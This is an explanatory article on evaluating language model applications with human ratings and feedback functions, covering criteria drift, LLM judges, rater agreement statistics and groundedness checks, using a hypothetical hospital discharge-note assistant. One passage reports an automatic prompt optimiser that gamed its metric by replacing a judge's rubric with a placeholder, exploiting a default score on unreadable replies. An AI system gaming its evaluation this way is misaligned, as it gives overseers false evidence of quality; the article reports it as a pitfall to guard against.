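# Evaluating New Language Model Applications with Human Ratings and Automated Feedback Functions

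## Why new applications lack a ready-made test, and what feedback functions are

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. An application is a product or pipeline built on such a model for a particular task, such as a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their pensions. Evaluating an application means finding out how often its outputs are good enough for the people who rely on them. Where every input has one right output, developers can keep a list of inputs and right outputs and count the matches. New language model applications rarely come with such a list, so developers instead have people judge some of the outputs and have programs, called feedback functions, score all of them. When developers combine the two methods, they use a small number of human judgements to check, and if necessary correct, a large number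 of automatic scores.

### The model's score and the application's

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, so anyone can run a model on it and compare the result with those of other models. The score describes the model, so two applications that run on the same model have the same benchmark score, even if one has a careful prompt and a good document search and the other has neither. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, distinguish model-level evaluation from product-level evaluation, which covers the whole system, its interface and the setting in which people use it. Several of the 19 practitioners they interviewed looked at public benchmarks and leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite on a product in use. One described such suites as "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

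A medical trial gives an idea of how far apart the two levels can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups worked with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The transcripts explain part of the gap. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message omitted information the model needed, and users often left the model's correct suggestions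 out of their final answers.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the questions while their users succeeded less than 20% of the time. All three models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the measured gap may well be out of date. But worried patients still often omit or jumble facts that an exam question would present clearly.

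### Why there is no answer key

Some teams build a benchmark for their own application. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, which are applications that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. All 20 agents were already serving real users. Five had a benchmark built by their team, and the teams behind the other 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which a team gives different users different versions and compares the results.

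Hardly any data is public in regulated fields such as health care, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another difficulty was that one team gave every client its own tools and local dialogue, so a test made for one client would not have worked for the next. In insurance, an error may come to light long afterwards, through a financial loss or a delayed approval. Coding is an exception because a program passes or fails its tests within minutes.

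Free text is also hard to test because many different outputs can be right, and more data would not change that. Suppose the reference answer is "Take one tablet in the morning and one in the evening." The answer "You need two a day, about twelve hours apart" is fine but shares almost no words with it, while "Take one tablet in the morning and none in the evening" is dangerous but differs by only one word. BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures used for translations and summaries, count overlapping words and phrases, so they would score the dangerous answer higher. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, report that such measures track human judgements of medical text poorly.

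*AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark drawn from companies' production tasks, adds that the goals are often unwritten and that they change with the business. An answer key may therefore be out of date within months.

### Two sources of evidence

Without a ready-made test, developers have to judge the outputs as they come. A human rating is a person's explicit judgement of one output, from a user's thumbs-up to an expert's score on a criterion. A criterion is one stated property that an output can pass or fail, such as "every statement is supported by the note". A feedback function is a program that takes an output and its context and returns a score. It may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or a language model. A feedback function that uses a prompted large language model (LLM) to do the scoring is called an LLM judge.

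Human ratings are meaningful because they come from the kind of person whose opinion counts, but they are scarce. The physicians whose ratings Croxford and colleagues used needed about 10 minutes on average to assess one machine-written summary of a patient's records, while the best LLM judge took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents. An automated score means little, though, until someone compares it with what people think of the same output. Croxford and colleagues could show that their judge scored much as physicians do only because seven physicians had rated the summaries first.

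Practitioners seem to have reached the same conclusion. Of the 31 survey respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate deployed agents, 74% relied on people, 52% used an LLM judge, and many did both. All the interviewed teams that used a judge also had people review the output.

### Where the term comes from

TruEra, a company that made software for testing and monitoring machine learning models, proposed feedback functions in 2023. Its paper *What’s Missing to Evaluate Foundation Models at Scale* describes them as "a method for augmenting explicitly provided human feedback". A feedback function takes text generated by a model or an application, and some metadata, and returns a score. TruEra argued that developers can collect only a limited number of human ratings, whereas testing and monitoring require a score for every output.

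Its example is OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Users can rate a response directly, but a function can also track the sentiment of what they type, such as "no, wrong again," and treat it as a sign of how good the responses are. This covers every conversation, even when users don't rate a response. However, sentiment is only a proxy for quality. A patient who has just had bad news will write unhappily however good the explanation was, and a patient who has received a confident error may write back with thanks. TruEra's follow-up article, *Evaluating the Long Tail*, concedes that the second problem applies to user feedback in general.

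TruEra introduced feedback functions by analogy with labeling functions, which come from research on training classifiers. A classifier needs many labeled examples, and hiring experts to label them is expensive. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proposed that experts instead write short programs that each label part of the data, with errors allowed. In an example from *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022), one function labels an email "spam" if it asks for a money transfer, and another labels it "no spam" if the sender is in the user's contact list. A labeling function can also abstain. One function in *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) looks for the word "causes" between the name of a chemical and the name of a disease. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease does, and nothing if the word is missing.

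The functions will contradict each other, and the system resolves these conflicts without using any correct labels. In the simplest version, function *i* labels an item with probability βᵢ, and its label is correct with probability αᵢ. The system looks for the values of α and β that make the observed agreements and conflicts most likely. It then uses these values to weight the functions and trains a classifier on the combined labels. This version assumes that the functions make errors independently once the true label is fixed. Ratner and colleagues also give a version for functions that depend on each other.

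Labeling functions and feedback functions both put a person's insight into a program once, and the program then applies it to everything. They differ in how their output is used. A labeling function produces training data, and Ratner and colleagues still assume a small, separate hand-labelled set for testing the finished classifier. A feedback function's output is itself the test result, so no later stage can catch its errors. Feedback functions therefore also need human labels to be checked against, and for a new application these can only come from a sample of human ratings.

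TruEra also described a more direct link between the two sources. A person marks a batch of answers as correct or incorrect, the developer trains a classifier on those marks, and the classifier scores all later answers. A hospital project has since done much the same with discharge summaries, which record a hospital stay and the care that should follow it. According to *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, clinicians rated 1,876 summaries between 2017 and 2021. The project trained language models to recognise text that clinicians had judged "perfect", tested them on a held-back tenth of the ratings, and then ran them on a far larger set of summaries from the same years.

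Feedback functions now also go by other names. TruEra, whose platform the data company Snowflake has acquired, started the open-source library TruLens. In version 2.7, TruLens replaced its "Feedback" class with one called "Metric", with no change in what the code does (TruLens, 2026). MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking experiments, calls feedback functions "scorers".

### Helpful, honest and harmless

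A feedback function needs criteria to score against, and TruEra took its criteria from Anthropic, an AI company. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI system aligned with human values if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task clearly and efficiently and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty (it should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence) and does not mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

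The researchers chose these words partly because they are easy to remember, and they considered a fourth, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to correction. They acknowledged that the criteria are at least somewhat subjective and can conflict, as when an honest answer hurts. They left it to whoever deploys a system to define the criteria and take responsibility for the definitions. The list is therefore a starting point for an application, and a criterion such as "harmless" needs a more specific definition before anyone can score it.

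TruLens' *Honest, Harmless and Helpful Evaluations* adapts these three criteria to applications and reduces honesty to giving accurate information and reliably finding and using the information the task requires. TruEra went further and replaced honesty with accuracy, asking reviewers to judge whether a model is "helpful, accurate and harmless". An accurate answer can still be worded with far too much confidence, but a rater who has the source document can check accuracy line by line.

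TruEra's demonstration used much narrower criteria. TruEra asked three OpenAI models, ada, babbage and text-davinci-003, all long since superseded, "How do I know if my LLM is hallucinating in production?" Ada's reply was about cool and dry conditions. Babbage's suggested that the LLM might have a mental disorder. Text-davinci-003's recommended watching performance metrics and error messages. A fourth model, gpt-3.5-turbo, judged the replies using a separate prompt for each criterion, and text-davinci-003 came out best. The "harmless" criterion required only that the response offer no health advice.

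Anyone who reads the three replies would pick the same winner, so the result is poor evidence that the judge can distinguish answers of similar quality. One prompt is also far too few to estimate a pass rate, because a model that fails half the time still passes a single trial half the time. A question about monitoring software gives a model little reason to offer health advice. TruEra also reported no human ratings to compare with the judge's scores. The company called its prompts simplistic and went on to set pass thresholds on a larger sample of responses, which addresses the pass rate but not the missing human ratings.

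### Scalable and meaningful

TruLens' *Feedback Functions* arranges the available kinds of evaluation along two axes, how scalable they are and how meaningful.

| Kind of evaluation | Scalable | Meaningful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain experts, often the developers themselves | No | Yes, gives a deep understanding of the core uses |
| Users' thumbs up or down | Slightly more, still expensive | Yes, though the ratings vary a lot |
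| Word overlap (BLEU, ROUGE) | Extremely | Often not, too tied to wording |
| Medium-sized models such as BERT | Yes, fairly cheap | Yes, sometimes only after further training |
| Large language models as judges | Can be quite expensive in bulk | Yes, and can give reasons for a score |

A developer can read the value on the first axis from an invoice but must predict the value on the second, which for automatic methods depends on the task. TruLens states that LLM-based evaluations can agree with humans "at a very high rate". This may be true for tasks where people have checked, but the rate is unknown for an application that nobody has tested. TruLens' *Evaluation using Feedback Functions* prefers feedback functions to general benchmarks because they measure the developer's own application on its own data. This is a good reason to consider them relevant, but it doesn't show that their scores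 are correct.

### A running example

For example, a hospital might offer patients an assistant that explains their discharge notes. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* cites estimates that up to 78% of patients misunderstand key elements of their care and discharge instructions. Language models may be able to help. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* describes two studies in which readers of a letter written by GPT-4 scored higher on comprehension than readers of a conventional one.

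A patient at the invented hospital might open their note and ask whether to keep taking their old blood pressure tablets, and the assistant would answer from the note. No answer key exists for such questions because the notes are private, every patient's note is different, and each question has many good answers. TruEra's version of "harmless" wouldn't help either, since explaining someone's medication could easily count as health advice.

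The hospital has logged 2,200 answers, and a feedback function scores all of them. Clinicians also rate 200, which the hospital draws at random so that every logged answer has the same chance of selection. These 200 are the rated sample, and the other 2,000 have only the function's score. At the 10 minutes per item that Croxford and colleagues report, clinicians would need about 33 hours to rate the sample and about 367 to rate all 2,200. The true figures are probably lower, because answers to single questions are shorter than summaries of whole records. An LLM judge that takes 22 seconds and costs 5 cents per answer would score the whole log in under 14 hours, for about $110.

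## Setting the criteria and collecting human ratings

Before the hospital's clinicians can rate 200 answers, someone has to decide what makes an answer good enough. Practitioners who teach evaluation advise against writing the requirements first and handing them to the raters, because people discover many of their requirements only when they see an answer that breaks one.

### From reading outputs to written criteria

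Teams often start with informal "vibe checks", in which they try out the application and note whether the results feel right. Twelve of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed began this way. One of them, who worked on an educational platform, kept a list of what he liked and disliked and turned it into explicit criteria.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, make a procedure out of this first reading, which they adapt from qualitative research. With the later steps from their longer guide, *AI Evals*, it runs roughly as follows:

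1. Collect a varied set of real outputs, with the inputs and any documents the application used.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read them and write free-form notes on anything that looks wrong.
3. Group similar notes into named kinds of failure, and count each kind.
4. Write a pass/fail criterion for each kind of failure that matters.
5. Rate outputs against the criteria.
6. Revise any criterion that raters find unclear or incomplete, and rate again.

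The notes should cover everything that makes the product less useful, even where the model is not at fault. If a shopping assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader writes that down and leaves the cause for later. The guide recommends reading at least 30 outputs without help from a language model, because its guesses could influence the reader. After that, a model can propose groupings, but a person must check them. In one example, users repeatedly complain about "lag", and a model groups the complaints under general performance issues, so the team misses a recurring problem with slow responses.

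Yan (2024), in *AlignEval*, describes two kinds of bad criteria that teams write when they skip the reading. Some concern defects that hardly ever occur, such as spelling mistakes, and others demand things the technology cannot yet do. Both take effort away from defects that occur regularly.

### Criteria for the discharge-note assistant

"Helpful", "accurate" and "harmless" are too broad to rate directly. Fourteen of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described breaking down such terms. One of them, for example, broke "useful" down into "saves money or improves quality".

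Suppose a patient's note says to stop amlodipine, the blood pressure tablet they took before, and to start ramipril once a day. The patient asks whether to keep taking the old tablets. The hospital might use one criterion for each aim:

| Aim | Criterion | An answer that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | The patient can act on the answer | "Please follow the medication changes in your note." |
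| Accurate | Every statement is supported by the note | "Stop amlodipine, because it made your ankles swell." (The note gives no reason.) |
| Harmless | The answer gives no new medical advice and none that contradicts the note | "Stop amlodipine, start ramipril, and take ibuprofen for any headaches." |

The ibuprofen answer also fails the accuracy criterion, since the note doesn't mention ibuprofen. The third criterion is still worth having because the hospital will want to count answers that could harm the patient separately. An invented reason may only confuse the patient, but ibuprofen can make ramipril less effective and harm the kidneys.

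Suppose a clinician reads an answer that ends "If you feel faint, call your doctor." Fainting isn't in the note, so the answer fails the current criteria, but the clinician thinks it is the right advice for someone on a new blood pressure tablet. The criteria need an exception for advice to contact a doctor, and someone has to recheck the answers rated before the change.

### Criteria drift and the EvalGen study

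People need criteria to grade outputs, but their criteria change as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks.

EvalGen builds on SPADE (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024), a fully automatic system based on the observation that developers reveal their criteria when they edit a prompt. For example, a developer who adds "Don't reference race in your answer" has probably seen an output that did. SPADE uses GPT-4 to turn each change between successive versions of a prompt into candidate checks. A few edits can produce more than 50 candidates, many of them redundant or vague, so SPADE uses a small number of labelled outputs to select a minimal set that catches bad outputs without failing too many good ones.

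In EvalGen, GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, which the user can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, which may be short programs or prompts for an LLM judge. The user marks outputs as good or bad while the candidates run. EvalGen then keeps, for each criterion, the candidate that best matches the user's marks.

The match depends on two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that they fail. An output counts as failed if it fails any check in the set. EvalGen combines the two rates in a harmonic mean:

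alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. A set of checks that fails every output has perfect coverage but an FFR of 100%, so its alignment is zero.

EvalGen also chooses which outputs the user sees. It scores each output by adding up the pass rates of the checks that the output fails, because failing a check that most outputs pass is a stronger sign of a bad output than failing one that nearly all outputs fail. It then alternates between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs, so the user should see both bad and good ones.

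The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE on two applications that ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo. One extracted symptoms, medication and other details from 84 medical records without revealing personal information, and the other wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output. They gave SPADE all the grades but gave EvalGen only 16 for each application.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
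| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs and SPADE about 24, although SPADE had more than twice as many checks. On the medical records, human input reduced the number of checks but didn't help catch more bad outputs, and both sets missed two thirds of them. The product checks also wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. The researchers had wanted the checks to fail at most 10% of good outputs, but SPADE found no acceptable set until they raised the limit to 40%.

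It is hard to tell how much of the product result comes from people choosing the criteria, because EvalGen and SPADE also differ in how they select checks, and the research team that chose EvalGen's criteria had graded the outputs too.

Nine developers then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The application they worked on extracted up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Eight developers were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. But suggestions based on the prompt can easily miss requirements that the prompt doesn't state. One of the two participants who graded some outputs first said they had found rules missing from the prompt while grading. A participant who had started with the suggestions said "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

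Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

People could also interpret the same rule differently. All nine had a rule against extracting hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one person wanted Nike left out entirely, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. Both ended up with a check that searched for the symbol, which matched only the second person's grades. More grading would not have helped the first person, because EvalGen could only choose among its candidate checks, and all of them were based on the same misreading of the rule.

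At the end, the participants rated how well they felt the checks aligned with their grades, from 1 to 7. Their scores were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5, with a median of 4, the midpoint of the scale. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Nine volunteers in short sessions are enough to show that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or how long it lasts.

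The researchers doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare evaluation to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. *AI Evals*, more practically, recommends reading outputs until new ones no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones. These views are compatible because criteria may stop changing for one version of an application and start changing again when a new model or prompt produces different outputs.

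### What later studies add

Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 practitioners correct a language model's scores on tasks such as sorting patients by urgency and screening CVs. The practitioners too found their criteria gradually, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" This support is only partly independent, since Shankar also led the EvalGen study. The researchers' tool, Attune, compares records in pairs to derive criteria, which the user can then edit.

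*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on spreadsheets. In its example, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt enters formulas, and another pastes in the correct numbers, which will be wrong as soon as someone edits the data. Criteria based only on the request might score both attempts equally, but seeing them side by side makes the missing criterion obvious. *RubricCraft* also looks for three other defects: criteria that demand something the task doesn't require, criteria that every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and criteria that a judge cannot decide from the evidence.

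Their criteria passed 29.5% of wrong spreadsheets, against 42.6% for criteria that the same model wrote from the task and the source workbook. But their system also had access to the differences between a correct solution and the original file, so the gain doesn't come from comparing attempts alone. A separate test used attempts by three different models to repair the criteria. AI agents reviewed 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. Some of the harmful ones made the criteria accept a mistake that all three models had made.

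People who adjust their criteria to the outputs run the same risk. Allowing "call your doctor" brings the clinician's criterion closer to what patients need. But if clinicians relaxed "every statement is supported" to "most statements" because so many answers contained one made-up statement, they would be lowering the standard to suit the assistant. The EvalGen participants who settled for mostly proper nouns may have done either. Writing down the reason for each change helps a team tell later whether it improved the criterion or lowered the standard.

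Raters can also change a rating without changing their criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual scores varied a lot between the two ratings, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their score exactly. The weight people gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria did not change significantly. Much of the variation may therefore have been noise, which rewording the criteria would not entirely remove. Research ideas are unusually hard to judge, so clinicians who compare an answer with a note should be more consistent.

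Practice alone may not make raters more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. They often confused the criteria with one another, and tended to find an answer credible because it cited many sources, whether or not those sources were real or relevant. Each criterion therefore needs examples of borderline passes and failures as well as a definition.

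### Who rates, and what they record

Users know whether an answer helped them, but developers can't learn from a thumbs-down what went wrong. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues found these ratings of little use in legal research, where an answer can go wrong in several specific ways. Some teams therefore add a menu of likely complaints. Another interviewee, who worked on voice interfaces for cars, recalled test sessions in which the technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result.

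Crowdworkers suit judgements that need no special knowledge, such as whether a reply sounds polite. For everything else, *AI Evals* recommends giving a single subject expert the final say, at least in small and medium-sized companies. Larger projects can divide the work. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of language models in Russian, the researchers tested annotators before hiring them, gave the specialised criteria to expert panels, and added raters for two very subjective criteria.

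The hospital needs clinicians to judge whether the note supports an answer and whether the answer adds medical advice that isn't in the note. Clinicians are less able to judge whether a patient could act on the answer, because patients may not understand wording that seems clear to a clinician. The hospital can ask a few patients to read some answers while it is developing that criterion.

*AI Evals* recommends pass/fail verdicts over a scale from 1 to 5. Raters differ over what separates a 3 from a 4, and they can avoid a hard decision by choosing the middle. Detecting a change on a scale also takes a larger sample. If partial success matters, a team can split a property into several pass/fail checks, such as one for each of five facts an answer should include.

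Some evidence favours scales. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), 12 graduate students rated 150 items on each of three scales, and people and LLM judges agreed most closely when they used the 0-to-5 scale. This is useful for qualities that come in degrees, such as an answer's friendliness. It matters less for the hospital, because a note either supports every statement in an answer or it doesn't.

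EvalGen collected one overall verdict per output to save time. Three of its nine users found it hard to keep every criterion in mind at once, and an overall "bad" doesn't show which criterion the output failed. The hospital's clinicians therefore give three verdicts per answer, and an answer passes only if it passes all three. The clinicians don't need to judge anything a program can measure exactly. Several EvalGen users didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count.

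### Keeping the ratings unbiased

A team looking for failures should sample the outputs most likely to contain them. In the EvalGen study, checks based on 16 randomly drawn outputs varied widely in quality over ten trials, and samples based on the suspicion scores did better. But a team cannot use a sample chosen for suspicious outputs to estimate how common failures are. The hospital can look for failures in answers from a trial run and randomly select the 200 answers that will represent its log.

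Raters should not see each other's verdicts, the feedback function's score or, if the team is comparing versions, which version wrote the answer. Even a proposed label can influence them. In *TRACE* (2026), three raters independently confirmed or rejected labels for faults that the researchers had planted in records of AI systems at work. In 470 verdicts they never called a label incorrect. The labels may well have been right, but the raters may also have gone along with what they were shown. Labels that raters choose themselves are stronger evidence.

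Raters should see the items in random order, so that tiredness or growing strictness doesn't affect one group of answers more than another. A team can also include some items twice, without telling the raters, to measure how consistent each rater is. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled turns of phrase in research papers. One gave the same label again on 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the other on 67. One of the two also labelled 5.6% of the items from recent papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in the next, on a different day.

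When a criterion changes, raters have to recheck every earlier answer that the change could affect, including those that passed. The maintainers of a benchmark for customer-service agents revised the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) applied the new criteria to 800 old results, and 77 verdicts flipped, some to pass and some to fail. Two models swapped places in the ranking, although neither had produced any new output. Software can help find the affected answers. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that searches earlier records whenever a reviewer notes a new kind of failure.

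A team that adjusts its criteria and feedback functions until they fit a set of ratings can no longer use those ratings for a fair test, because the fit may not extend to new outputs. Teams therefore usually keep two sets of ratings: a development set, which they use as often as they like, and a held-out set, which they use only after the criteria and feedback functions are final.

*Seq@K* (2026), a study of how models revise their work after feedback, is a good example of the procedure. The researchers split the tasks at random into development and held-out sets, keeping all attempts at a task in the same set. They revised the annotation instructions wherever two annotators disagreed on the development examples, then froze the instructions before anyone annotated the held-out examples.

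The hospital can do the same, using its trial answers as the development set and the 200 random answers as the held-out set. No patient should appear in both. If one patient asks three questions about the same note, a function tuned on two of the answers may do unusually well on the third. If the clinicians find a serious gap in the criteria while rating the 200 answers, they should fix it and re-rate all 200. If any of those answers prompted the developers to change the function, they can no longer treat that answer as held-out.

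### Measuring agreement between raters

If two clinicians often disagree about the same answers, the criterion may be unclear. Suppose they independently rate 50 answers for whether the note supports every statement:

| | Clinician B passes | Clinician B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician A passes | 31 | 4 |
| Clinician A fails | 4 | 11 |

They agree on 42 of 50 answers, or 84%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since both pass most answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

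κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each clinician kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Each clinician passes 35 of 50 answers, or 70%. By chance, both would pass an answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so pₑ is 58%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.62, which means the clinicians achieved about 62% of the agreement possible beyond chance. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement, but the boundaries are conventions and don't reflect how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

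Kappa can be misleading when nearly every answer passes. If the clinicians had both passed 42 answers, never both failed one, and split on the other 8 as before, they would still agree 84% of the time. But expected agreement would be about 85%, which would put kappa slightly below zero. The negative value would reflect that they never agreed on a failure, but it would not mean that they rated at random. *TRACE* reports a milder case. Its raters confirmed almost every label, but kappa fell as low as 0.45 in some sessions, so the paper treats raw agreement as the main evidence. It is best to report both raw agreement and kappa, along with the full table of verdicts.

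A disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 is worse than one between 4 and 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa multiplies each disagreement by the square of its size, so the first counts 16 times as much as the second. Two students rated 20 tasks for *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) without seeing each other's scores and reached a weighted kappa of 0.90, though that figure is not very precise with so few tasks.

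Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works for any number of raters and for several types of scale, and it allows for items that some raters skipped. It compares observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For the clinicians, Dₒ is 8/50, or 0.16. Dₑ is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 100 differ. With 70 passes and 30 failures, that is 2 × 70 × 30 / (100 × 99), or about 0.42. Alpha is therefore also 0.62. The two measures are usually close when two people rate every item and pass about the same share.

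Agreement varies by criterion, so the hospital should calculate it separately for each of its three. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people who rated the same online comments had an alpha of 0.81 for how respectful a comment was, but only 0.54 for a question about status. Crowdworkers in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reached 0.86 on the sentiment of a text and 0.68 on its toxicity, which is more subjective.

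The eight split verdicts divide evenly, so neither clinician is stricter overall, and the cause probably lies in particular kinds of answer. Perhaps one clinician accepts "take it in the morning" when the only instruction in the note is "once a day", and the other doesn't. *AI Evals* advises raters to meet after they have rated independently, find the wording that led to each split, and add a rule or an example that would settle it. They then re-rate the affected answers, and an expert decides any that remain in dispute. The hospital should still report the agreement from before the meeting, because verdicts are no longer independent once raters have discussed them.

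## Writing feedback functions for helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness

The hospital now has three criteria and a set of trial answers that clinicians have rated, so it can write a feedback function for each criterion. TruLens divides a feedback function that uses a model into two parts: the model, and the prompts and code that turn the model's reply into a score. Developers can change each part separately. For example, the hospital could run the same accuracy check with a cheap model on questions about visiting hours and an expensive one on questions about medication. Each combination makes different errors, so the hospital needs to compare each one with human ratings.

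### Kinds of function, from cheapest to dearest

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | What it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code rule | The answer, sometimes the note | Pass or fail, or a count | Length, format, forbidden or missing words |
| User behaviour | The log of a conversation | A sign of trouble, such as a repeated question | Finding answers worth reading |
| Trained classifier | A text | A probability | Narrow judgements with hundreds of labelled examples |
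| Entailment model | Two texts | The probability that the second follows from the first | Whether a source supports a claim |
| LLM judge | Instructions, the answer and any evidence | A verdict, usually with a reason | Judgements that depend on meaning and context |
| Judge with tools | The same, plus a search engine, database or code | A verdict after one or more checks | Facts that aren't in the text |

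Rules are fast and always give the same result for the same text, but that result depends on wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a rule for evaluating systems that extract problematic passages from contracts. An extract passed if at least half of all the words in it and a human reviewer's extract, taken together, appeared in both. Extracts that left out boilerplate failed, although people considered them correct.

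The code around a judge can also go wrong. One of Wahi's programs recorded a score of 3 out of 5 whenever it could not read the judge's reply. An automatic optimiser then replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, which made the replies unreadable. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real scores, so the program selected the prompt with no rubric as the best one. A feedback function should report an error when it cannot produce a score.

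User behaviour takes almost no effort to record, but like the sentiment of users' messages, it is only a proxy for quality. A patient may ask the same question twice because the first answer was unclear or because they forgot it.

A small classifier, like the one the hospital project trained on clinicians' ratings of discharge summaries, needs little computing power and can run on the hospital's own computers. It is unreliable on anything rare in its training data. If most of the rated summaries are about medication tablets, for example, it may do badly on wound care.

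Entailment models are small language models trained to detect whether one text follows from another. From "take ramipril 2.5 mg once a day" it follows that the patient takes ramipril daily, but not that they take it at night. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested such a model on answers written from retrieved documents, in which people had marked the errors. Used on its own, the model found 64% of the errors. When the researchers organised its results into a graph linking each claim to its evidence, it found 92.7% and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than an LLM judge, which found 91.5%. But on summaries that paraphrased their source, it flagged 96% of those with invented content and 92% of the correct ones. The discharge-note assistant constantly paraphrases, for example by turning "b.d." into "twice a day", so an entailment model is a risky choice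 for it.

Judges that use tools can look up information missing from the text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claimed dose that the judge needs to compare with current prescribing information. The survey found uneven gains over ordinary judges on benchmarks of human preference, and it lists cost and reliability among the open problems. The hospital's accuracy criterion is only whether the note supports the answer, so its judge doesn't need a search tool. Searching could even do harm, because a doctor may have chosen an unusual dose on purpose, and a judge that trusted the prescribing information over the note would pass an answer that contradicts the note.

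### Accuracy: checking each claim against the note

A groundedness check tests whether a source supports an answer. It splits the answer into claims, looks for support for each one, and combines the results.

Suppose the note gives the ramipril dose as 2.5 mg, and the assistant writes, "Stop taking your amlodipine. Take ramipril once a day instead. Each dose is 5 mg."

| Claim | Closest text in the note | Score |
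| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient should stop amlodipine | "Stop amlodipine" | 1 |
| The patient should take ramipril once a day | "Start ramipril 2.5 mg once a day" | 1 |
| Each dose of ramipril is 5 mg | "Start ramipril 2.5 mg once a day" | 0 |

The third claim has to name ramipril, because nobody could check "each dose is 5 mg" by itself.

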